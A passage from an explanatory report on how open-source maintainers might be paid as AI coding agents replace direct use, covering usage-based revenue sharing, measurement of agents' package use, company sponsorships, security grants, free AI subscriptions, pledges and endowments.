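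The amounts depend heavily on the version. An organisation with 50 users would pay $50 a month, and if its files listed 200 packages, each would get 25 cents. The post, which evakhoury circulated as *Proposal for GitHub to charge users for open source dependencies*, also suggested a voluntary tool that would charge $5 a month for each dependency, or $1,000 for the same organisation. The organisation could instead choose a cheaper price of $1 per employee.

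GitHub could introduce the fee without persuading rival AI companies to join or monitoring what anyone's agent did. Dependency files look the same whether a person or an AI wrote the software, so direct users would contribute too. But a dependency file records only that a program needs a package, so a mention in a forgotten experiment counts as much as one in a bank's payment system. The simplest files also leave out the dependencies of dependencies, though programmers often keep a more detailed "lock file" that includes them. Finished applications would get little or nothing, because other programs don't list them as dependencies.

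The risk of fraud would again depend on how GitHub divided the money. If it pooled all fees and counted every mention, anyone could fill repositories with files listing their own packages. If each organisation's fee went only to packages in its own files, fake repositories would mostly return the fraudster's own money.

Chad Whitacre, who worked on open-source funding at the software company Sentry, had earlier suggested adding a line for open source to cloud providers' invoices. Ronacher, then his colleague, discusses a version in which customers of services such as Amazon's AWS would pay an extra 3% for open source.

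Ronacher sees appeal in funding open source through a line on an invoice companies already receive, because this would avoid most of the work a donation requires. Somebody has to propose a donation, explain what the company gets in return and win approval. An engineering team that rents more servers, by contrast, soon adds load balancers, firewalls and log storage with hardly any discussion. Ronacher calls this "accidental spending", because the extra costs grow with the infrastructure and people notice them only later. The invoice line could be compulsory, like a tax on a restaurant bill, or a suggested amount that customers could change, like a tip.

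Ronacher nevertheless doubts that it would work, because easier collection could make fair distribution harder. His example is rrweb, a package at the core of Sentry's tool for replaying what users did on a website. Sentry keeps its own copy of a particular version, so rrweb does not appear in its list of dependencies. An automatic system would therefore miss rrweb, which Sentry values more than any algorithm could detect. Ronacher concludes that deliberate funding works better, at least for now. He was promoting such a scheme at the time, but an AI platform's records would have the same gap if its agents worked with copied code.

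### Why AI companies might not join

Spotify needs permission from rights holders to play their music, whereas an open-source licence already gives AI companies permission to use the code. Maintainers therefore can't threaten to withdraw permission if the payments stop. Koren argues that the free-riding cannot continue if open source is to survive, but a company that ignored this argument would not be breaking the licence.

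AI companies have an interest in keeping packages maintained because their agents build on them, but each company gains by letting the others pay. Suppose there are five platforms of equal size, and every dollar paid to maintainers brings the group $3 of benefit. If all five contribute a dollar, each gets $3 back, a net gain of $2. But a company that drops out while the others keep paying saves its dollar and loses only 60 cents of benefit, which leaves it 40 cents better off than if it had stayed.

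A dominant platform might contribute even if no others did. If each dollar contributed produced $3 in benefits across all platforms, one with 40% of the market would get back $1.20. Smaller companies could sign an agreement that took effect only when enough rivals had joined, so that none had to go first. Competition authorities might object if the companies also agreed on what to charge customers. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from opting out, but a government would have to impose it.

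After proposing the invoice line, Whitacre had a couple of conversations with businesses that might have adopted it, and found that the "coordination and will" the economists call for are "quite costly". He doesn't name the companies or describe their objections, and so few conversations cannot show that the idea is hopeless. They do suggest that having the technical infrastructure solves the easier part of the problem. In February 2026, a month after the paper, he was still discussing the Spotify model as a proposal.

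He also remarks that artists "don't love Spotify", though he links to the company's response. Musicians usually complain that streaming pays too little, and maintainers could have the same complaint. Whitacre quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, who doubts that people would ever accept an amount as enough "unless it is forced, taxed". Even a small payment is an improvement for a maintainer who currently gets nothing from AI-mediated users, but the maintainer could end up worse off if sponsors decided that their AI subscription covered their obligation to open source and cancelled their donations.

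Models that people run on their own computers are a harder problem, because there is no subscription revenue to share and no platform to record what the agent loads. Paying users would have to make up the shortfall. If a quarter of the 700 AI-mediated users in the example used local models and paid nothing, the other 525 would each have to bring in $1.12 to sustain entry, which is more than a direct user was worth. Keeping users as well off as before would take 47 cents from each paying user instead of 35. Higher charges on the paid platforms would give people another reason to run a model themselves.

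## Measuring and crediting use by AI agents

Paying maintainers for use by AI agents requires knowing which packages the agents used. Koren and colleagues treat this as the easy part, because coding assistants already identify the packages they import. But an agent can also benefit from a project without importing it, by writing code that resembles a package in its training data or by answering a question from the project's documentation.

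| What the agent does | What record exists | Who holds it | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a package | The install command and a download log | The AI platform and the registry | Whether anyone went on to use the package |
| Calls a package that is already installed | An import statement in the code | The user and the AI platform | How much the finished program relies on the package |
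| Writes code resembling a package seen in training | None that names the package | Nobody | The source, unless someone searches the training data |
| Answers a question from the documentation | A request to the website | The documentation's host and the AI platform | Answers the model gives from its training or a stored copy |

### Installing and calling packages

An agent installs a package by running a command that contains the package's name, so the AI platform can easily log it. The registry also logs the download. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) explains that PyPI's log records the package, its version, the time and the type of installer program. People and agents often use the same installer, so the log does not reliably separate them. Some software tries to detect agents from the environment it runs in. The developers of one such tool, PyPI's *agenthint*, call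 its results advisory and unsuitable for authentication, so a payment scheme would need something harder to fake.

Counting only newly added packages would miss most of agents' package use. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that five coding agents had proposed to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The agents imported an outside package in 21.8% of the changes but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, so they usually worked with packages the project already had. The 21.8% figure also understates use, because an agent editing a file that already imports a package does not need to import it again.

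An import statement does not always give the package's registry name. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, put 112 Python questions to six models. The answers used 87 libraries, four of which the researchers could not automatically match to a package. One was "sklearn", the name programmers use to import scikit-learn. PyPI also has a deprecated entry called "sklearn", so a payment system that relied on the import name would credit the wrong package. Another was "myapp", a placeholder in the models' code. A table of known aliases would solve most of these problems.

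For installed and imported packages, the economists are right that collecting the data would cost little. The data would be harder to trust, because the AI platform with the best record would also owe the money. If the platform paid a fixed share of its income, undercounting would save it nothing, but it could still favour packages it owned. Koren and colleagues therefore specify audited data. An auditor could run sample sessions and compare the platform's log with the code the agent produced.

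### Why download counts mislead

Registries already publish download counts, which maintainers could check without relying on an AI company. But according to npm's *numeric precision matters*, its count is only the number of times its servers delivered a package file. It includes downloads by automated build servers, mirrors that keep copies of the registry, and robots that download every package for analysis. It leaves out most repeat installations because they use a copy already on the machine. npm recommends the counts as a rough guide to popularity and warns that they don't show how many users a package has.

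These errors affect some packages more than others. In *PyPI in the face*, lesteve writes that an ordinary user's installations count only once per version because the installer keeps a local copy. A package with weekly releases can therefore get 52 downloads a year from a user who keeps it up to date, while a package that needs no changes gets one.

Company repositories also distort download counts. Many companies fetch packages through a repository of their own, so a single public download can serve thousands of programmers. JFrog's *Coding Agents Just Reopened Your Software Supply Chain Blind Spot* warns that coding agents download from the public registries by default. JFrog sells company repositories, so it has an interest in the warning. If the warning is right, a company's public downloads could rise when it adopts agents, even if it uses the same packages as before.

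Registries serve so many downloads that each would earn almost nothing. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* forecasts more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, so a fund of $1 billion a year would pay about a hundredth of a cent for each. Sudden bursts could still be lucrative. Amplifying's *npm downloads* reports that daily installs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week in May 2026, then fell straight back. Amplifying, a firm that studies which tools AI agents use, notes that one automated system repeatedly downloading a package can cause a jump like this. At a hundredth of a cent each, the extra installs would have earned about $8,000 to $32,000.

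People can also inflate the numbers on purpose. Shen and Sood used a script to raise the median downloads of a random set of Python packages from about 20 to 100, and the extra downloads counted as human. Three months later, they found no detectable effect on other people's downloads or on activity in the projects. Buying GitHub stars for new packages did not help either. This suggests that fake popularity attracts few real users, although the boosts were small and the experiments did not test whether AI models respond to such numbers.

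### Code without an import

An agent that needs to cache results (store them for reuse) can install a package or write the code itself. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested this by giving Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, open-ended requests in four new projects. With the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent wrote its own code in 11% of cases where it made a choice. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the share was 21.4%. For caching alone, it rose from zero to 57%. The alternatives included paid services as well as open-source packages, so these figures do not measure how much income maintainers would lose, but they suggest that counting imports will miss a growing part of what agents build.

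Custom code does not have to come from any particular package. For code that closely resembles one, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for looking for the source. The tool represents each piece of code in a collection as a list of numbers, with similar code getting similar numbers. It uses these numbers to find the 100 pieces closest to the new code, then ranks them by how many short sequences of characters they share with it. Narrowing the search first avoids a detailed comparison with every file, which would be impractical for the billions of files that models learn from.

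In a test with 100,000 pieces of code, the tool matched the standard plagiarism-detection method on fragments of 30 tokens and beat it by up to 5.4% on longer ones. The researchers cut these fragments from the collection and changed some names at random, but did not test model-generated code. They also limited the search to exact copies and copies with changed names, because more heavily altered code may have no single source. Even a close match does not prove that the model learned the code from the matching project.

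The tool also needs access to the training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where models' data comes from, lists which code models learn from, and how much, as an open question. *DebugLM* (2026) proposes attaching source labels to the data during training, because the link to the source is lost once the data becomes part of the model. Only the company training the model could add these labels, and they would have to identify individual packages. For now, payments based on resemblance would rely on guesses about where the code came from.

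Much of the recent work on "attribution" tracks AI's role in writing code rather than the open-source projects the AI drew on. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) identifies which AI model wrote a piece of code. *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposed standard from the company behind the coding tool Cursor, records which lines an AI wrote and expressly excludes the training data behind them. Nesbitt (2026), who studies package registries, examined changes to 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages and found that the share crediting an AI tool rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

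Agents could add a similar line naming the projects they consulted. Guidance from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, supports a limited version of this. An agent's declaration that it used "no third party material" is not based on any check, but a record of what it did use can be helpful. The record could include the files and web pages the agent opened while working, but not everything that shaped the model during training.

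### Reading the documentation

When an agent opens a documentation page, the website's host can log the request, usually with a label that identifies the program. Mintlify's *The internet is being read by agents* reports 222 million agent requests and 62 million human visits in November 2026 across the documentation sites Mintlify hosts. The agents' share was 78%, up from the 15.2% that Yang (2026), a Mintlify employee, gives for the start of the year. GitBook (2026), another host, reports that the AI share of its traffic rose from under 10% in January 2025 to about 41% that December.

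Hosts can count agents, as these figures show, but the counts do not measure how many people the documentation helped. One question can lead an agent to open a dozen pages, and a request is not the same as a visit. Much of this documentation also belongs to commercial products. Human readership on Mintlify's sites grew by a fifth between February and August 2026, unlike traffic to Tailwind's documentation, possibly because Mintlify gained customers. The logs also omit questions that a model answers from its training without opening a page.

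### Which packages would get the money

Paying projects by use would send money to the packages that AI models choose. Twist, Syme and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Love Python* that eight models strongly preferred well-known libraries such as NumPy, a package for numerical work. In up to 48% of cases, NumPy was unnecessary and the reference solution did not use it. Latendresse and colleagues found that the typical recommended package was more than seven years old and had 6,962 GitHub stars.

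These were older models answering isolated questions. In the real projects that Twist and Zhang studied, agents imported 3,988 different outside packages, probably because they followed choices people had already made. The web framework React still appeared in more than a third of the JavaScript and TypeScript changes that imported an outside package.

A new model can also suddenly change who gets paid. In the first edition of Amplifying's test, run in February and reported in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), Zustand, a package that keeps track of a web application's data, received 65% of the choices in its category. With Fable 5 it received 47%, and a rival called TanStack Query was chosen most often. Tailwind's share of the choices for styling fell only from 68% to 63%, so payment by use would have kept money coming to Tailwind Labs. Zustand's maintainers would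 have lost more than a quarter of their share without doing anything wrong. Averaging payments over a year or two would soften such drops, but newer packages would wait longer for their money.

### What users would reveal

Koren and colleagues expect the collection of audited package data to be "minimally invasive of user privacy". An AI platform already handles the user's code, and a monthly total for each package would not reveal who used it. But the effect on privacy depends on how the platform divides the money. Dividing it in proportion to package loads requires only totals, while the user-centric rule, which makes fake use much less profitable, requires a list of packages for each subscriber. The platform could do the user-centric calculation itself and publish only the results, but an auditor would still have to inspect some individual records.

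Those records could be sensitive. The packages a company uses may reveal that it is building a trading system or a medical product. The names of its private packages are also a security risk. Nesbitt warns that AI models can leak them, which makes it easier for an attacker to publish a harmful package under the same name and trick the company's systems into installing it. A platform could reduce this risk by deleting every name that does not match a known public package before it stores the log.

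Download data can reveal much more when combined with other sources. A speaker at Conf42 (2024), a technology conference, described a service that relays package downloads and matches the internet addresses behind them with commercial databases. The analysis covered more than a billion downloads from about 19 million anonymised origins. Such matching can help a maintainer find companies to sell to, but a revenue-sharing scheme doesn't need it. The economists' answer is therefore reasonable if the rules prohibit collecting addresses and limit how long individual records are kept.

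### Credit without payment

Some proposals avoid most of the measurement problem by asking for recognition or donations. npm lets maintainers put a funding link in their package's metadata, and a command described in Debian's *npm-fund* manual lists all of a project's dependencies that are seeking money, including indirect ones the programmer has never heard of. But someone has to think to run the command, which is less likely when an agent handles the packages. An AI platform could show the same list at the end of a session without collecting any new data.

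A more intrusive version predates coding agents. In *npm install funding*, feross displayed a sponsor's message whenever someone installed certain packages, and used the sponsor's money to pay for maintenance. He ended the experiment after a few days. The same message would probably be worth less to a sponsor today, because an agent may be the only one to read it.

In *I built a protocol that asks AI coding agents to credit*, an open-source maintainer writing as attribution.md proposes a small file with a request for agents to suggest starring a project on GitHub. The user decides whether to star it. No agent supported the file at launch, and the maintainer admitted that it does nothing until one does. After a commenter pointed out that an agent can use 30 libraries in a session, far too many for separate requests, the maintainer suggested combining the requests in one list. The proposal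 covers projects whose files or documentation the agent reads, not general patterns it learned in training. It also relies on stars bringing funding and contributors. Shen and Sood's experiment casts some doubt on whether stars bring contributors, although a star from a real user may still encourage a maintainer.

A documentation file such as llms.txt, which Tailwind declined to add, could include a funding link, but agents would not be obliged to pass it on. There is also no general agreement on the format. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Engine Optimization (AEO)* that Google Search does not officially recommend llms.txt as a standard, even though another Google team has built an experimental check for it.

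AI assistants could also cite a project's documentation in their answers, which would help readers find the project. However, citations would be a weak basis for payment. *Tracing the Data Trail* describes a framework for checking whether a cited document supports an answer, but several tutorials may support the same sentence, and the model may have learned it from none of them.

Huginn, an experimental tool described by Karma, goes beyond crediting maintainers and helps users pay them. The user names a package, and an agent traces its dependencies, looks up the maintainers' addresses on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and proposes how to divide a sum among them. A person must approve the plan before any money is sent. This makes donating easier, but donors still choose how much to give.

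### Paying for documentation

In *AI search should sustain open source, not just index it* (2024), Eric Holscher argued that AI companies should pay for open-source documentation, as OpenAI had begun to pay news publishers for articles. Holscher works on Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for many projects. He offered to license some or all of it and pass part of the revenue on to the projects. Ideally, AI search would also send readers to the documentation sites, where advertising would bring in more money.

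Holscher accepts that open-source licences already let AI companies train on the software without paying. He argues that paying is in the companies' own interest because they need current, authoritative information about software, want developers' goodwill, and will need new open-source code to train future models. A shared host could also negotiate for thousands of projects too small to get a deal themselves, and its logs would record which pages agents read.

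The host has less bargaining power than a newspaper because much of the documentation has an open licence, and agents can often learn how a package works from the files that come with it. A deal would also reward projects by how often their documentation is read, so a confusing package that agents have to look up ten times could earn more than one they understand immediately. Paying by the number of users whose agents consulted a project would help, but the host would need that number from the AI company.

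A website could instead charge the agent directly. Under x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published in May 2025, the site responds to a request with a price, and the agent sends a digital payment and repeats the request. Spark's *x402* reports 165 million transactions worth about $50 million by April 2026, an average of about 30 cents each. These transactions paid for all kinds of online resources, not only documentation. Each payment would record the use, so a maintainer would not have to trust the AI platform's count.

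The income would depend on how often agents came back. If a direct user was worth $1 a year and the maintainer charged a tenth of a cent per page, each AI-mediated user's agent would have to open 840 pages a year to bring in the 84 cents needed to sustain entry. A higher price would reduce that number, but it would also make agents more likely to rely on their training or a free copy.

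## Sponsorship, grants and free tools from AI companies

AI companies can also support maintainers without measuring anything, by sponsoring projects, making grants or giving away their tools. Tailwind Labs laid off three of its four engineers in January 2026. Within two days, on 8 January, the hosting company Vercel, Google's AI Studio team, the AI website builder Lovable and several smaller companies announced they would sponsor its Tailwind framework, PPC Land reports. Lovable's founder, Anton Osika, wrote that every app built on Lovable uses Tailwind, and urged other founders to sponsor it too.

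### What Tailwind's sponsors paid

Tailwind Labs offered companies three levels of sponsorship at the time:

| Level | Price per month | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $500 | Logo on the sponsors page |
| Ambassador | $2,500 | Logo on the homepage some of the time, and the paid components for the whole team |
| Partner | $5,000 | Permanent logo on the homepage, faster bug fixes and direct contact with the core developers |

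Individuals can join Tailwind Labs' *Insiders* programme for $120 a year.

Users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, estimated from the public list of sponsors that 29 companies were already paying a total of about $1.1 million a year, 16 of them at the top level. One user estimated that about five new partners, including Google, had added $300,000 a year. PPC Land also puts the earlier sponsorship at about $1 million, but its list of earlier sponsors includes two companies that announced their support on 8 January, so the earlier total may include some of the new money.

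Some of the forum's users thought a million dollars a year was plenty for a styling framework. The discussion turned to Blender, a much more complex 3D graphics program, and another user, who defended good salaries, counted 22 developers there for about €1.5 million. Tailwind Labs paid far more. It had advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $300,000 a year, so four engineers could use up the $1.1 million. The company had just laid off three engineers, and the extra $300,000 would cover one salary at that rate.

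In the spring, Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us that sponsorship covered all the expenses of the now smaller Tailwind Labs, even without product sales. But it replaced little of the lost revenue. If monthly revenue fell by his rough figure of $15,000 each month for three years, and the total drop was 80%, the company had been taking in about $8 million a year at its peak and lost more than $6 million of that. By that estimate, the new sponsors replaced about 5% of the loss.

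Maintaining an existing framework evidently costs much less than a successful one used to earn. Sponsorship that covers a small team's salaries can therefore keep Tailwind going, but developers have less reason to build new frameworks when a successful one earns less.

Wathan did not want to rely on sponsorship. In his interview with Tighten, he called it in many ways the best kind of revenue, because sponsors expect him only to maintain and improve the framework. But he feared companies would cut it first when money got tight. He also thought the story of AI costing people their jobs had given sponsors a good publicity opportunity, and he didn't know how long they would stay once that opportunity had passed.

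Sponsors pay partly for advertising. The founder of Resend, an email service for developers, says on Tailwind Labs' *Partners* page that a place on the homepage has put his company in front of exactly the developers it wants to reach. But a logo on a website is worth less if programmers have AI agents read the site for them. Direct access to Tailwind's developers should hold its value better. Vercel's chief of software says his team uses that access to resolve problems with the framework quickly.

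On 9 September 2026, Tailwind Labs stopped trying to grow its own business. Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the team would move to Shopify, an e-commerce company that already sponsored Tailwind and builds much of its software with it. The framework keeps its open-source licence and leadership, but the company has stopped selling its paid products to new customers. Neither side disclosed the price, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds "stable, long-term home" with Shopify acquisition*.

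By then, programmers were installing Tailwind more than 110 million times a week. If a framework that popular was looking for an owner eight months after its sponsors arrived, sponsorship was at best temporary support. Wathan's explanation is more positive. He says he had long wanted to develop Tailwind inside a real product, and Shopify offered one. The framework's future now depends heavily on a single company, although its licence would let others keep developing the code if Shopify lost interest. In late November the partners page still had an invitation to sponsors, without published prices, and the line that Tailwind "isn't owned by a big tech company".

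### $12.5 million for security

On 17 March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the year's largest joint gift, $12.5 million in security grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's initiatives manage the money. Alpha-Omega makes grants for security work, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brings together companies and projects that work on security.

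The grants are meant to help maintainers handle a large number of security reports, many from automated systems, that they lack the time and tools to deal with. AWS, which contributed $2.5 million, says the money will pay for tools, automation and training that help maintainers confirm real flaws, fix them and filter out worthless reports. OpenSSF also lists the long-term sustainability of open source as a goal, but none of the announced uses replaces the income maintainers lose when people stop visiting their projects.

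The donors' own products create some of the work for maintainers. According to AWS, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects in a first round of research. Finding these flaws is useful, but someone has to read each report, write a fix and publish a new release. A grant that helps with this lowers τ, the cost of sharing a package, but if AI tools have raised that cost by as much, the grant only offsets the increase.

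The announcement did not name the projects that would benefit. Alpha-Omega had previously made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in total, an average of somewhat under $300,000 each. Many went to organisations that look after a whole programming language or registry. The Python Software Foundation, for example, improved the detection of malicious packages on PyPI, and the Rust Foundation introduced a safer way to publish Rust packages. Grants have also paid for security audits and full-time security engineers.

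Concentrating the money makes sense for this purpose, although it means that most maintainers will receive none of it. Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser hopes to bring AI security assistance to hundreds of thousands of projects. If the foundation divided $12.5 million equally among the nearly 400,000 projects that other projects depend on, each would get about $32, whereas a better filter for false reports or a safer registry can help all of them at once.

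Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said in the foundation's press release that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He was talking about the load AI tools put on security teams, and he supported the programme because OpenSSF could give overworked maintainers practical help with the reports.

GitHub runs a smaller scheme that does pay projects directly. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, each project accepted for a session in late April is offered $10,000, a Copilot subscription, three weeks of security training and $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Only a project that needs a lot of computing would get the full value of the credits.

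### Free subscriptions for maintainers

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given maintainers free access to their coding tools. On 27 February, Anthropic offered up to 10,000 people six months of its $200-a-month Claude Max plan. Willison (2026) noted in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* that applicants had to be core maintainers of a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly npm downloads. Others could apply if they maintained something "the ecosystem quietly depends on".

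OpenAI followed a week later. Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, reports that it offered maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, which also costs $200 a month and includes Codex. Some maintainers could also get access to a security tool. OpenAI set no numerical thresholds, though it asked applicants about their stars and downloads. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Open Source Fund*, calls the programme an explicit counter to Anthropic's efforts to win over developers, and adds that projects can receive up to $25,000 in credits for automated use of OpenAI's models. The credits come from a $1 million fund, enough for 40 projects at the maximum amount.

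Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their programmes open for months. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers free Claude Max access to open source developers*, gave 30 June as the closing date for applications, but Anthropic was still accepting them in late November, when it was offering six months of a plan called Claude Ultra. OpenAI was still taking applications in late August, according to its *Codex for Open Source*.

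Individual maintainers have less certainty. Under Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, a subscription does not renew automatically. Maintainers can apply again when it runs out, but Anthropic need not accept them and can end the programme at any time. A maintainer who joined in early March would have had to reapply, pay or give up the subscription in early September.

Anthropic has also made it easier to qualify. *Thank you for everything you ship* no longer mentions stars, and a maintainer can now qualify with 200,000 monthly downloads across all registries, 500 code repositories that depend on their packages, or 100 accepted contributions to other people's projects in a year. This is fairer to maintainers of infrastructure packages that many programs need but few people look at. It also brings in Python and Java maintainers, whose downloads from other registries did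 not count towards the original npm threshold. The limit is still 10,000 recipients, so more people are now eligible for the same number of places.

### Why a free tool is not income

At $200 a month, six months of Claude Max costs $1,200. Anthropic pauses existing subscriptions for the six months, so a maintainer who was already paying for Claude Max saves that amount and can spend it on anything. A maintainer who would not have paid $200 a month gets something worth less to them than $1,200. They cannot sell it or pass it on to a colleague, so it doesn't help them pay rent or hire a second maintainer. Recipients also agree to let Anthropic name them and their projects publicly, which helps a company that sells coding tools promote itself.

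A free tool can still save a maintainer time. O'Toole, who created the database rqlite, thanked OpenAI for his subscription and plans to use it for coding, reviewing changes, sorting bug reports and routine release work. OpenAI says the programme is meant to reduce the load of coding and review. A maintainer with a good salary but little free time may find this more useful than a small payment.

If 70% of users switched to AI agents and brought maintainers nothing, the reward for sharing a package would fall by 70%. According to the economists' equations, a tool could keep the number of packages the same on its own only if it also cut the work of sharing and maintaining a package by 70%. Users would then be as well off as before, because AI agents would make up for a drop of about a third in the average quality of packages. But developers would start 70% fewer projects, because building one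 would take as much work as it did before AI, for 30% of the old reward.

A saving that large looks unlikely with current tools. Demirer and colleagues found a 30% rise in releases, which would mean about 23% less work per release if developers worked the same hours. Some maintainers were already using these tools before they were given away, so free access saves them money but no additional time.

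The subscriptions also go mainly to developers whose projects are already successful, rather than to those whose packages are barely worth sharing. A developer with a promising new package and 50 users could ask for an exception, but would struggle to argue that the ecosystem depends on the package.

Erik Thorelli of CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, argues for cash sponsorships in All Things Open's *The million dollar question*. He says maintainers know what they need better than any company offering them free products. One project may need a designer, another a lawyer or a few months of someone's full attention. CodeRabbit has pledged $1 million in cash for the year.

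CodeRabbit also gives its tool to every public project on GitHub without requiring an application, and close to 100,000 projects use it. If the company divided its $1 million among them, each would get about $10. Free tools appeal to the companies that make them largely because they can offer the software to every project that wants it, whereas a useful amount of cash can go to only a few projects, and someone has to choose them.

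### Can anyone live on a tip jar?

A major advantage of gifts over the revenue-sharing schemes is that companies have already made some. Vercel and Google took two days to announce their support for Tailwind, without having to reach an agreement with rivals, wait for a new law or count what agents installed. Donors can also support projects that usage logs miss, as Sentry could with rrweb, and can easily correct a mistake by giving the money to someone else the next year.

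Maintainers bear the risk of that flexibility. Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols, who argues that businesses should have to pay for access, has served on the boards of several small nonprofits and considers voluntary donations no way to fund anything of value. "You can't live off one-off charity donations," he writes in The Register's *Open source isn't a tip jar*. A maintainer who gives up a job needs to know the money will still be there next year, which neither a grant nor a six-month subscription guarantees.

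He was also unimpressed by the $12.5 million. He put the donors' combined market value at about $7.7 trillion and calculated that the equivalent gift from someone earning $100,000 a year would be 16 cents. The arithmetic is right, but it compares the companies' total value with a person's annual income. The gift would be a larger share of what the companies earn in a year, though still a very small one.

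He gives more informative figures on maintainers' pay, from a 2024 report by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers. According to the report, 60% of maintainers are unpaid and 60% have quit or considered quitting. Of those who are paid, only 26% earn more than $1,000 a year from their projects. For people earning so little, even modest, dependable payments could matter a great deal. The figures also predate most use of coding agents, so a remedy that only restored income lost to AI would leave most of these maintainers with very little.

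Koren argues that popular libraries will find sponsors but niche projects will not. AI companies' actions in 2026 largely support him. The subscriptions had popularity thresholds, and much of Alpha-Omega's earlier money went to major foundations. Tailwind's experience suggests that even popularity is not always enough. Wathan told Tighten that some of the companies that began sponsoring Tailwind in January had not replied when he approached them earlier. Tailwind was just as widely used then, but nobody was talking about its layoffs. Maintainers whose income falls without publicity can't count on the same response.

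The sums are also tiny compared with the estimated $7.7 billion a year that organisations already contribute to open source, mostly in employees' working time. The $12.5 million grant is 0.16% of that. The total rises to about $27 million, or 0.35%, after adding 10,000 Claude subscriptions at full price, OpenAI's $1 million fund, CodeRabbit's pledge and Tailwind's new sponsors. This leaves out OpenAI's free subscriptions, since its programme page gives no limit on their number.

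How companies use their employees' time therefore matters much more than what AI companies give away. If companies decided that AI agents made it less necessary for staff to work on open source, and the $7.7 billion fell by 1%, the loss would be worth $77 million, almost three times all of these gifts together.

Tailwind's developers now work for a company that needs their framework, so their pay no longer depends on documentation visits or sponsors' goodwill. Few maintainers could make the same move. A small package may save a thousand companies an hour of work each without being important enough for any of them to hire its maintainer.

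## Company pledges, endowments and public money

Few maintainers will get an offer like Shopify's, and AI companies can end their gifts at any time. Chad Whitacre wants longer-lasting sources of money that do not depend on how people use the software. In his February 2026 reply to the economists, he describes three "levers" for funding open source. Commercialisation means earning money from a related product, as Tailwind Labs did. Social validation means getting companies and individuals to pay because others will think well of them for it. Taxation means a government collects the money and hands it out.

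Whitacre agrees with the economists that AI threatens commercialisation, but he had a stake in the alternatives. His examples of social validation are the Open Source Pledge, which he led, and the Open Source Endowment, where he sat on the board. He disclosed his direct involvement in both and his job at Sentry, one of the Pledge's largest contributors. He has since left all three positions.

If people who use open-source software through AI bring in nothing for maintainers, sustaining entry would require 84% of maintainers' original reward to come from sources that don't depend on usage. Company pledges, endowments and public money would all count towards that share.

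### $2,000 for every developer

The Open Source Pledge's *Join the Pledge* requires a company to pay at least $2,000 a year for each developer it employs. The company chooses which maintainers or foundations to support and pays them directly. It must also publish its number of developers, its total payments and the recipients, so that customers and competitors can see how much it gave.

The Open Source Pledge's *Member Companies* lists 37 members, which have paid maintainers $9.2 million since the launch, half of it in the past year. They employ about 800 developers and pay maintainers an average of $5,700 per developer, nearly three times the pledge's minimum. Four companies, Sentry, Posit, HeroDevs and CodeRabbit, provide two thirds of the money, so the total would fall sharply if one or two of them left. Sentry, at least, had paid for five years in a row as of 2025, Whitacre (2026) reported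 in *Another year, another $750,000 to Open Source maintainers*.

The Pledge's members are small companies. The largest has 160 developers, and none of the big AI companies has joined. A company with 10,000 developers would have to pay $20 million a year, more than four times what all the current members pay together.

The minimum payment depends on how many developers a company employs, so it stays the same if they let agents read documentation for them but falls if the company employs fewer of them. If AI let a company do the same work with 60 developers instead of 100, its minimum payment would fall from $200,000 to $120,000, even though it used just as much open-source software. Basing the minimum on revenue would avoid this.

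### Paying a maintainer for good

The Open Source Endowment invests donations and funds grants from the returns, as many American universities do. Konstantin Vinogradov, a venture capital investor, founded it in February 2025 and launched it publicly a year later. According to its *Our Mission*, it has 117 donors and a fund of $767,000. It aims to earn 6–8% a year, spend 5% of the fund on grants and reinvest what remains after operating costs. At its present size, the fund would provide about $38,000 a year in grants.

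An endowment that pays out 5% a year would need $2 million to pay one maintainer $100,000 a year. If its investments earned 7%, or $140,000, the remaining $40,000 would stay in the fund, and the next year's payment would be $102,000, enough to keep up with 2% inflation. If they earned 6%, the payment would grow by only 1% a year, and after 20 years it would buy about 18% less than at the start. Operating costs would reduce it further.

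Bad years for the investments matter more. If they lost 20%, the fund would be down to $1.5 million after paying the maintainer, and the next payment would be $75,000. FOSS Force (2026), a news site about free software, warns that an oil crisis or a tariff war could cause losses that cut the Endowment's grants. It also suspects that the Endowment would have to earn back any losses before it paid out anything. A larger fund could smooth its payments by basing them on its average value over several years.

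The same 5% rule shows how much capital other amounts would need:

| Yearly payments | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| One grant of $5,000 | $100,000 |
| One maintainer at $100,000 | $2 million |
| What Pledge members paid in the past year, $4.6 million | $92 million |
| 1% of organisations' estimated yearly contribution to open source, $77 million | $1.5 billion |

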